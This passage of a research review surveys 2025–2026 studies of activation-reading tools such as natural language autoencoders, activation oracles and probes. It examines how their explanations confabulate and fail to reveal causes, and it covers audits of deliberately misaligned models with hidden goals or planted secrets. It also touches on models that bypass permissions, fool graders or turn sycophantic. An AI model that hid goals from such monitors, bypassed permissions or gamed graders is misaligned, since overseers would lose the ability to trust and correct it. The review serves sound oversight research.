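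The proof covers only the reconstruction score, but training also includes a warm start and a Kullback–Leibler penalty. After the warm start, the verbalizer already tends to write "rabbit" for activations about rabbits, and the penalty would discourage a switch to "mouse". The words therefore get their ordinary meanings from Claude's guesses and the penalty. Denamganaï also notes that the proof does not rule out a correlation between reconstruction and truth in the NLAs that training actually produces.

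Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that relies on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against a consistent swap of meanings, since a reconstructor that treats "mouse" as a rabbit could learn to treat the French "souris" the same way.

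Such codes do arise in small artificial systems. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained NLAs on a small model of invented stories and marketplace scenes. Each scene came from a template with a few blanks, so Dingeto knew which statements about it were true. In all five runs with standard training, the two halves of the NLA developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on, which Dingeto calls private codes. This wording had little effect on an independently trained reconstructor, while the true claims still affected its output, so the false wording was a convention between the two halves.

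### Picking out a state without explaining it

A text can identify an activation without explaining it, even if every word has its ordinary meaning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a text with two clauses, one stating that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

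The clause about "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, the score would not drop if the clause about bad news were deleted, or if it were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new words did not change the reconstruction. If the clause about bad news does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the guess closer to the activation, whether or not the clause is true.

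Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have exposed the error. In Pearl's hierarchy, a clause about what an activation does is a claim about interventions, while the reconstruction score uses only activations that researchers recorded without intervening.

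Šekrst and Geld argue that the rhyme experiment does not answer this objection, even though editing the text changed the model's behaviour. In their view, the edit moved the reconstruction to a different region, and the steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what that region does. They also suggest a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the steering may have acted like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalized. That would not show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

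Both replies seem right, but they are objections to the score more than to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used other methods to support their case-study findings. Šekrst and Geld's more serious objection is that such support is hardest to find where safety researchers most need it. A hypothesis about a rhyme is easy to test by steering, but when an NLA's text suggests that a model is pursuing a hidden goal, researchers may have nothing to check it against, because the answer is known only for deliberately misaligned models. Even for evaluation awareness, the supporting experiments show only that some internal state differs between evaluations and ordinary use. That state could instead represent artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format, and it would respond to the same manipulations.

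### An NLA that started from false statements

If the warm start gives the words their meanings, a bad warm start should produce bad explanations, and the reconstruction score may not reveal it. Denamganaï describes a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For the warm start of another, they told Claude to write statements related to each passage but entirely false. After the warm start, the NLA trained on false statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary one. By the end of reinforcement learning, the gap had nearly closed, with scores of 0.68 and 0.70.

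Reinforcement learning had hardly improved its claims. A language model judged only 0.7 percent of them plausible, meaning that they fit the passage, up from 0.08 percent before. In the ordinary NLA, the plausible share fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning. So two NLAs with nearly equal scores differed about tenfold in the share of their claims that were plausible, and neither was reliable.

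However, Claude's false statements usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly and often stayed close to its theme. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, which covers the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore have accounted for most of the reconstructor's accuracy. The reconstructor could also have learned which false statements tend to go with which kinds of passage.

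Reinforcement learning removed text that didn't help reconstruction. In one variation of the experiment, every description in the warm start ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up space. A false claim that varies with the activation can survive training because it carries information about the activation.

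These results come from one small model and a small data set, and the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA nevertheless had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another reason not to use FVE to compare how truthful NLAs are.

### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto tested individual claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims, a minimal edit replaced the claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the text alone. If the reconstruction became noticeably worse, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded. With r as a rescaled similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, the condition is

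r(original text) − r(edited text) > τ

The threshold τ determines how large a drop must be to count. With τ = 0.05, only 2.1 percent of the claims were grounded. A looser threshold gave 4.2 percent, and a stricter one gave 1.6 percent. Yet the texts as a whole reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A verbalizer could therefore get most specific claims wrong without losing much reward.

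The true figure is probably higher than 2 percent. When Dingeto used a similar test to look for a topic known to be in the activation, the test found it only 28 percent of the time. The activation may also lack many of the details, since linear readouts recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as the general topic.

A larger edit suggested that details matter more. An independent researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in each text with others of the same kind, such as Stripe Payment for Bing Maps. On Anthropic's released NLAs, this lowered the FVE by 0.394, while rewriting the general descriptions and keeping the names lowered it by only 0.103. If a text repeats or reinforces its details, changing them all may matter much more than changing one. In an NLA that the same researcher trained on a larger Qwen model, about 90 percent of the specific claims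 had no support in the input. But details can be useful without being true. Writing "James" where the passage has "Mike" still indicates that the passage mentions a man's name.

### More useful and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tracked these properties through training. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and used a language model to judge the texts. They measured usefulness by having the judge answer questions about the passage after seeing only the NLA's text, accuracy by having it compare each claim in the text with the passage, and writing quality by having it count unclear, contradictory or repetitive statements.

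As the FVE rose, the texts became more useful. Lek and colleagues compared each text with the text for a closely related passage that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right text as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio grew to between about 3 and 11, depending on the model, so the texts were conveying more than the general topic.

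The texts were also becoming less reliable. Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects into a "confabulation index". Its correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. High values are expected here, because each correlation covers successive stages of one training run, and any two quantities that rise during training will be strongly correlated. The index also doesn't measure accuracy alone, since it includes writing defects. Still, the results show that a rising FVE does not indicate that the texts are becoming more accurate.

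The results were similar for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. From their texts alone, the judge identified properties of the passage with 79 to 86 percent accuracy and chose its true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. But 76 to 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. A text can evidently be useful even when most of its individual claims are unsupported or wrong, which fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to read for themes.

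### True accounts and near misses

Someone using an NLA for oversight may need to tell a true account from a false one that closely resembles it. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 real chatbot conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model read the NLA's text for an activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that best matched it.

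The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. However, a judge may notice that one account looks different from the others without using any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and reported how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right evidence covered:

gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

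The judge scored 0.615 with the Qwen NLA's texts and 0.563 with texts from other conversations. The gain of 0.052 is 12 percent of the 0.437 between the lower score and 1. Denamganaï also paraphrased the true account to check that the judge was not just matching its wording.

| Evidence about the Qwen conversations | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by a language model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
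| NLA text, read by a language model | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA text, compared using the NLA's own reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, compared using the reconstructor | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

For Gemma, a language model reading the NLA's texts gained about 25 percent. The texts were much better at identifying the conversation. For Qwen, the judge ranked the right account above true accounts of *other* conversations about 86 percent of the time. Denamganaï notes that Chalnev had found something similar. Texts from Chalnev's NLA identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, which Chalnev took mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. A rough summary of the conversation would be enough for this kind of matching.

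Denamganaï's explanation is that NLA training never requires a text to rule out a similar but false account. That is plausible but unproven, and the last row of the table suggests another explanation. A single activation near the end of a conversation may lack some details of what came before, in which case no verbalizer could recover them from it. The near-perfect result for the transcript is also partly due to how Denamganaï selected the rivals, keeping only those that a language model could reject by reading the transcript.

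Private codes shared by a verbalizer and its reconstructor do not explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, recovered as much from Qwen's texts as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On Gemma's texts in their original wording, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, so Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some conventions. But both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from near misses.

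All the accounts in these lineups describe the conversation, and none describes what caused the model's answer. Denamganaï separately tested one causal claim, that a hint had changed the answer, and the NLA texts helped little there either.

### Changing the reward

A direct remedy is to reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. The researcher who swapped the names and numbers added a reward for the share of them that appear in the input. If a text mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" is in the passage, the extra score is 0.5. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Greater accuracy about names and numbers therefore did not worsen reconstruction, at least for this one model. But the reward only checks for exact matches with the input. It can't check claims that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test, and it may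 lead the verbalizer to quote the input instead of describing what the model does with it.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. They point out that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward a true and useful text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The text "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. A reconstructor that then guesses "right" has a squared error of 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, or 2 on average. Without the text, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the text earns no reward.

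In the Flow-NLA method, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and must estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" rules out "up" and improves the estimate. The verbalizer's reward depends on the error at many noise levels, from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. Together, these errors give a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text, apart from a term that is the same for every text. The reward can therefore reflect everything the text reveals about which activations are likely.

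| Model and training | Properties of the passage identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, ordinary NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, ordinary NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

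The texts contained fewer false claims, but 61 to 73 percent of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted. They remained about as useful for identifying properties of the passage, but for Qwen and Apertus they were slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the results, and that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. The relabelling argument also applies to Flow-NLA. If the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" and the new reconstructor swapped them back, the reward would be the same.

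### Changing the model or testing the text

Dingeto proposes training the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the model during training. Each one tries to predict a chosen fact from an activation, such as whether a certain word occurred in the passage, and its error becomes part of the model's own loss:

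language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w sets the balance between the two goals. After training, Dingeto discards the predictors and fits new ones to check that the activations contain the information and that the model has not merely adapted to the original predictors.

On the artificial scenes, new NLAs for the retrained model described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The method worked only partly on a real language model, Pythia-160M. New linear probes very reliably detected whether a chosen word had occurred, but a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time. For a model without the extra training, a verbalizer almost never stated them correctly.

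The probes may be more useful as a check on the text. Dingeto had an adversary edit the texts to contain lies but still score well on reconstruction. The edits removed about 87 percent of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A probe on the RECAP model still ranked a true claim above a false one 95 percent of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

This protection covers only facts that developers have chosen in advance and can label, so it would be hard to apply to a hidden goal that nobody has thought of. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information, as with BERT's parts of speech.

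Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that does test what role an activation plays. Researchers would first separate the claims that identify an activation from those about its role. They would then edit a claim about its role and run both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, as in the rhyme experiment. If the reconstruction did not change, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it did, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changed as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld would accept untested claims in exploratory work if researchers clearly label them as hypotheses, but they want claims about an activation's role to pass such a test before they are used in a safety audit. The test would sometimes miss true claims, since steering changed the rhyme only about half the time even though the model was apparently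 planning to write "rabbit".

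## August to October 2026: activation readers tested on causal questions

A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do without the supposed cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test tools that read activations. The paper calls its edited prompts counterfactuals, but in Pearl's hierarchy the edits are interventions, because the researchers compare how often a behaviour occurs across many new responses.

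### Finding causes by editing prompts

Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs automatically in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
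3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard the weakly supported ones.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, it was wrong in only 1 of 30.

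In further experiments, Gemma made the mistake about 93 percent of the time when the prompt contained only the function, so the rest of the script was not responsible. A comment explaining what max and min actually did lowered the rate only to 73 percent. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57 percent. The agent concluded that names suggesting a range had misled Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they use the measured results as the truth instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between, which is sensible because with 30 responses per prompt, chance can easily shift a rate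 by 10 points. The false claims are plausible, since each comes from a hypothesis the agent considered worth testing.

They then removed claims about vague mechanisms, edits whose effects did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen and colleagues tested NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's prompt, much as they do with an NLA's verbalizer, and then ask any question about it. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes training the oracle to answer yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment, and to predict the text just before or after the activation. The oracle also learns to answer questions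 about hidden system prompts. This training does not reward the oracle for reconstructing the activation.

*Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover facts and harmful tendencies fine-tuned into a model, even when the input text contains no trace of them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by other researchers, found that the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that oracles gave confident but invented details when pushed for specifics. It attributes many apparent successes to "text inversion", in which an oracle infers the words near the activation and answers from those. A researcher who already has the transcript learns nothing new from such an answer.

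Text inversion cannot account for everything that activation readers produce. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA's verbalizer to three altered versions of the same model, each hiding a different secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers for the same conversation, so the difference must have come from the activations.

### Predictions with and without the tools

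In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it received nothing else. In each of the other conditions, it could also call one tool up to five times. For each oracle call, it chose a passage and a question. For each NLA or SAE call, it chose up to 32 positions. The NLA returned a text for each position, and the SAE returned the labels of the 15 most active features there.

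The table gives the AUROC for the Gemma claims. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

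No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The accuracy figures show that what Opus read did affect its predictions. The NLA raised its accuracy on false claims from 74 to 81 percent but lowered it on true claims from 73 to 63 percent. When the NLA's texts changed Opus's prediction, the new prediction was usually that the edit would make no difference.

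Poor use of the tools is an unlikely explanation. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and the other three researchers had helped develop NLAs. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64. AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. For short transcripts, they gave Opus the NLA's text for every token at once. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. None of this helped. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with or without visible reasoning, and for the unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims.

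### The missing link between cause and behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA's texts. A judge model searched them for any explicit statement that the feature targeted by the edit had caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. When it searched the texts for every token in the transcript, not only those Opus had chosen, it found one for 1.2 percent of the claims.

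The texts nearly always described the feature and the behaviour separately, but the transcript given to Opus already contained both. Vaguer hints of a connection between the two were more common, appearing for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Alone, these hints predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding the hints to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

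Opus therefore had to infer causes from which concepts appeared where, and this sometimes misled it. One user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's texts at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a famous streamer and that changing the default would not matter. Without the NLA, Opus had slightly favoured the right answer.

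In another case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's texts contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can generate text and models that can't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. This was an improvement, since the claim was false.

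Reconstruction can't be the whole explanation for these failures. An NLA's training does reward any text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it mentions causes. But the oracle helped no more than the NLA did, even though it wasn't trained to reconstruct anything and Opus could ask it about causes directly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would need access to the network's weights or circuits. Or they may contain it in a form that current tools don't extract.

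The first suggestion is partly convincing. Whether renaming the parameter would fix Gemma's mistake depends on how the network would process the edited prompt, but the activations come from a run on the original. The tools also had no training on the results of prompt edits, so they had never been rewarded for finding whatever evidence of such effects the activations contain.

### Ordinary behaviour and planted secrets

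The predictors could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and patching because a predictor that can intervene could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. Their finding is therefore not evidence against interpretability methods that intervene. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

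Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Safety audits deal with more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say a network may represent these more distinctly, but they add that failure on simple, checkable behaviours is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

The results contrast with those for deliberately altered models, where NLAs and oracles have helped auditors find hidden objectives and secrets. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning a narrow quirk into a model leaves something out of place. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active but don't appear in the conversation. When an ordinary prompt causes a mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, so the auditor has no out-of-place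 concept to look for.

*Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles trained from a model that already had a planted quirk rarely identified that quirk. This is a practical problem because developers may not have a version of their model from before an unwanted behaviour appeared.

A common defence of NLAs is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four case studies of this kind in the original NLA paper, including the planned rhyme and the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models whose training data predated the paper. In every case, both models included the reported cause in their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if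 a language model can list the likely causes from the behaviour alone, the harder task is choosing between them, which the CHIVE claims test.

This matters for Anthropic's system cards, which use such tools to describe what a model believed. The blog post gives the example of a statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools improve.

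### Hints that change an answer

The CHIVE results do not show whether the activations lacked the causal information or the tools failed to report it. Denamganaï addressed this question in October 2026 with an experiment on hints. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one. Each hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a glimpse of the grading code, or an answer from unauthorised access to a system.

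Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint and D when the professor favours D, so the hint changed its answer. For comparison, Denamganaï asked the same question with the professor favouring B, and Qwen still answered B. In both transcripts, Qwen gives the answer the professor favours. Only the run without a hint, which the judge never saw, shows which hint changed the answer. The judge had to choose between two accounts, that the hint drove the answer or that the answer was Qwen's own.

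A judge who knew the correct answers could often tell which hints had changed an answer, because those hints always pointed to a wrong option, while the comparison hints usually pointed to the right one. On one of the two question sets, a rule based on this difference alone scored 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. Denamganaï therefore also scored the cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

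The NLA's texts were of little use. None of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The texts closed at most 8 percent of the gap between the score with unrelated evidence and a perfect score, whichever method Denamganaï used to compare them with the two accounts. Yet a linear probe on the same activations distinguished the two kinds of case, with an AUROC of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on the two question sets and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. On one set, the probe scored 0.84 for Qwen questions where the model's own answer was also wrong, so knowing the right answers could not help, though the margin of error was wide (0.67 to 0.96).

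So the activations did contain relevant information that the texts left out, but that information may not have represented the hint's causal role. The model always gave the hinted answer in these cases, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the hint conflicted with the answer the model would otherwise have given. The probe also had the advantage, which the NLA lacked, of learning from the results of interventions, because its training labels came from running the model with and without the hint.

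All the texts came from a single position, just before the answer, and texts from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint. Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle on Gemma, and the oracle's answers helped no more than the NLA's texts. This was a weak test of oracles, because Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text" and used an activation from a layer it had not been trained on.

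### Social pressure and unreliable judges

*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a smaller study by Sood, found the same gap with a different method. Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C, and counted a model as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. Sood then used a simple classifier to try to recover what had happened from the words in the NLA's texts.

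On survey questions, the classifier identified the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Where Sood could measure it, the classifier also identified the direction of the pressure, at 0.81 or higher. But it was barely better than chance at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer, scoring between 0.58 and 0.60. For the two kinds of pressure where Sood made the comparison, the texts predicted this no better than the answer alone did. A linear probe on the activations scored 0.86 when the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, and 0.68 when it was the stated preference of an invented person.

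The results differed on one data set, in which users agreed or disagreed with claims, for example that private firms have too much influence on research into language processing. There the classifier scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. Sood attributes this to the data, which contained only 32 distinct claims with much shared wording. That may be right, but it is also possible that NLA texts reveal more about influence in some settings than in others.

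Sood also tested whether reconstruction would reward an NLA for reporting influence, by adding a sentence to each text saying that the user's opinion had swayed the model, or that it hadn't. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both made the reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence did. Sood's explanation is that training never rewarded the verbalizer for mentioning the influence. The lack of reward could also be a result of the omission. If the verbalizer almost never writes such sentences, the reconstructor has had no chance to learn what they imply about an activation.

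Another of Sood's checks bears on the CHIVE diagnosis. Sood planted a distinctive word in every text from a swayed model and in none of the others, then used a language model as a judge to pick the swayed text from each pair. Picking the text with that word every time would have given a perfect score, but the judge was right only 43 percent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 percent for Gemma, where guessing would give 50 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also relied on a judge for their figure of 0.6 percent. They checked the statements it flagged by hand, which catches false alarms but not missed statements, so the true figure could be higher. Their main result does not depend on that figure, because Opus's predictions failed to improve regardless of what the texts contained.

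### Reasoning steps in mathematics problems

A model's answer can also depend on intermediate steps that it never writes down. If NLA texts revealed those steps, they might explain an answer even without using the word "because". *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a June 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, tested this on about 900 competition math problems. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had to answer without written working, and the researchers read the NLA's text for the last position before the answer.

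The analysis focused on the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of them. Before a correct answer, 76 percent of Gemma's texts and 60 percent of Llama's contained at least a hint of reasoning that could have led to it, but only 16 percent of each model's texts even loosely resembled a chain of reasoning. The texts were much less informative before wrong answers. Of 763 wrong answers from Gemma on the full set, only two had a text containing a mistake that convincingly explained the answer.

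The hints of reasoning may be guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented NLA-style texts after seeing only the problem, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten as with the real text. The NLAs were also too imprecise to capture small details reliably. When the researchers varied only the price in a problem about cans of soup, all three NLAs they tested, including one for Qwen, had larger reconstruction errors than a constant guess of the average activation. The activations came from about two thirds of the way through the network, where the models may not have done much reasoning yet.

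Predictions drawn from NLA texts are similarly mixed. Bai (2026), in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, collected an NLA's texts for story-writing prompts and had a language model extract predictions about the story to come. Of the predictions that did not merely restate the prompt, 61 percent matched the story that Qwen2.5-7B wrote.

One of the two convincing mistakes in the mathematics study shows how easily a causal test can mislead. The problem was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's text mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a simple test for primes, of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited the text to refer to powers of two and steered Gemma with the difference between the two reconstructions, Gemma answered 6.

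The researchers' next test casts doubt on whether this result is the kind of confirmation that Šekrst and Geld ask for. They repeated the procedure on 65 problems where a text suggested an error that they could edit out. Steering with a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and steering with the edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected it in 10. Apparently, almost any steering of that strength had a chance of correcting Gemma's answer. A successful edit is therefore evidence for a particular explanation only if unrelated edits of the same strength usually fail.

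## November 2025 to August 2026: training models to predict the effects of interventions

NLAs, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles did not help predict the effects of prompt edits, but none of them had been trained on records of such effects. Other researchers have collected these records by running a target model with and without some change, then trained either another model or the target itself to predict the result. The training labels are therefore outcomes of interventions.

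### An early version with restaurant reviews

Suppose a network N predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and one review praises the food but complains about the service. To measure how much the complaint lowered the rating, we would ideally compare the review with one the same diner would have written after good service, but that review doesn't exist. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used two substitutes. Crowdworkers edited real reviews to change only one aspect, which gave 19,684 training pairs. The researchers also matched real reviews that differed in only one aspect, which gave 74,574 pairs.

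They then trained a second network, the proxy P, to meet two conditions:

P(x) ≈ N(x),  P(x, t) ≈ N(x̃)

Here x is a review, x̃ is its edited version, and t is a token that stands for the edit, such as "service becomes positive". After training, P receives only the original review and the token and predicts the rating N would give the edited review.

Another version of P has no such token. Instead, the researchers run P on another review that describes good service, copy the values of a chosen group of hidden units into P's run on the original review, and train P to give N's rating for the edited review. The copied values are the only sign that the service has changed, so P has to keep its information about service in those units.

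Both versions beat earlier explanation methods on CEBaB, the benchmark that supplied the reviews, and P predicted ordinary ratings about as well as N did. But training determined where P stores information about service, and N may store it elsewhere. P therefore predicts how edits change N's ratings without describing how N computes them.

### Predicting what happens without a hint

Language models can learn to make such predictions in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They recorded whether removing the hint changed the model's answer, and what the new answer was. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict both from the hinted question. The hint changed the answer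 in about half of the cases, so always making the same prediction about whether it did would have been right only about half the time.

Before this training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9 percent of the time and predicted a changed answer in 8.6 percent of cases. Afterwards, it got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time.

Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour that it has to explain. The labels describe the model as it was before training, so its explanations could go out of date as it learns them. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this with the loss

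−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term rewards the correct explanation e for a question q, such as how the answer would change without the hint. The second penalises the model when its ordinary answers y differ from those of the original model, p₀.

Some answers changed anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 percent of the time on hinted questions, 82 percent when it explained whether telling a story in the first person would change its moral verdict, and 63 percent when it explained whether a user's stated role would change its decision to refuse a request. None of its training labels described the new behaviour. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

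Explanations also matched a model's behaviour when other training changed that behaviour at the same time. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions full of invented words, but gave it no explanations for them. It correctly described how a hint affected its answers to these questions 90.5 percent of the time. A second model, trained to explain ordinary hinted questions but never shown the nonsense ones, predicted the first model's answers only at chance. Explanations also matched the changed behaviour when the extra training used more realistic material, including warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic. Developers might therefore be able to collect explanation labels once and reuse them as a model changes.

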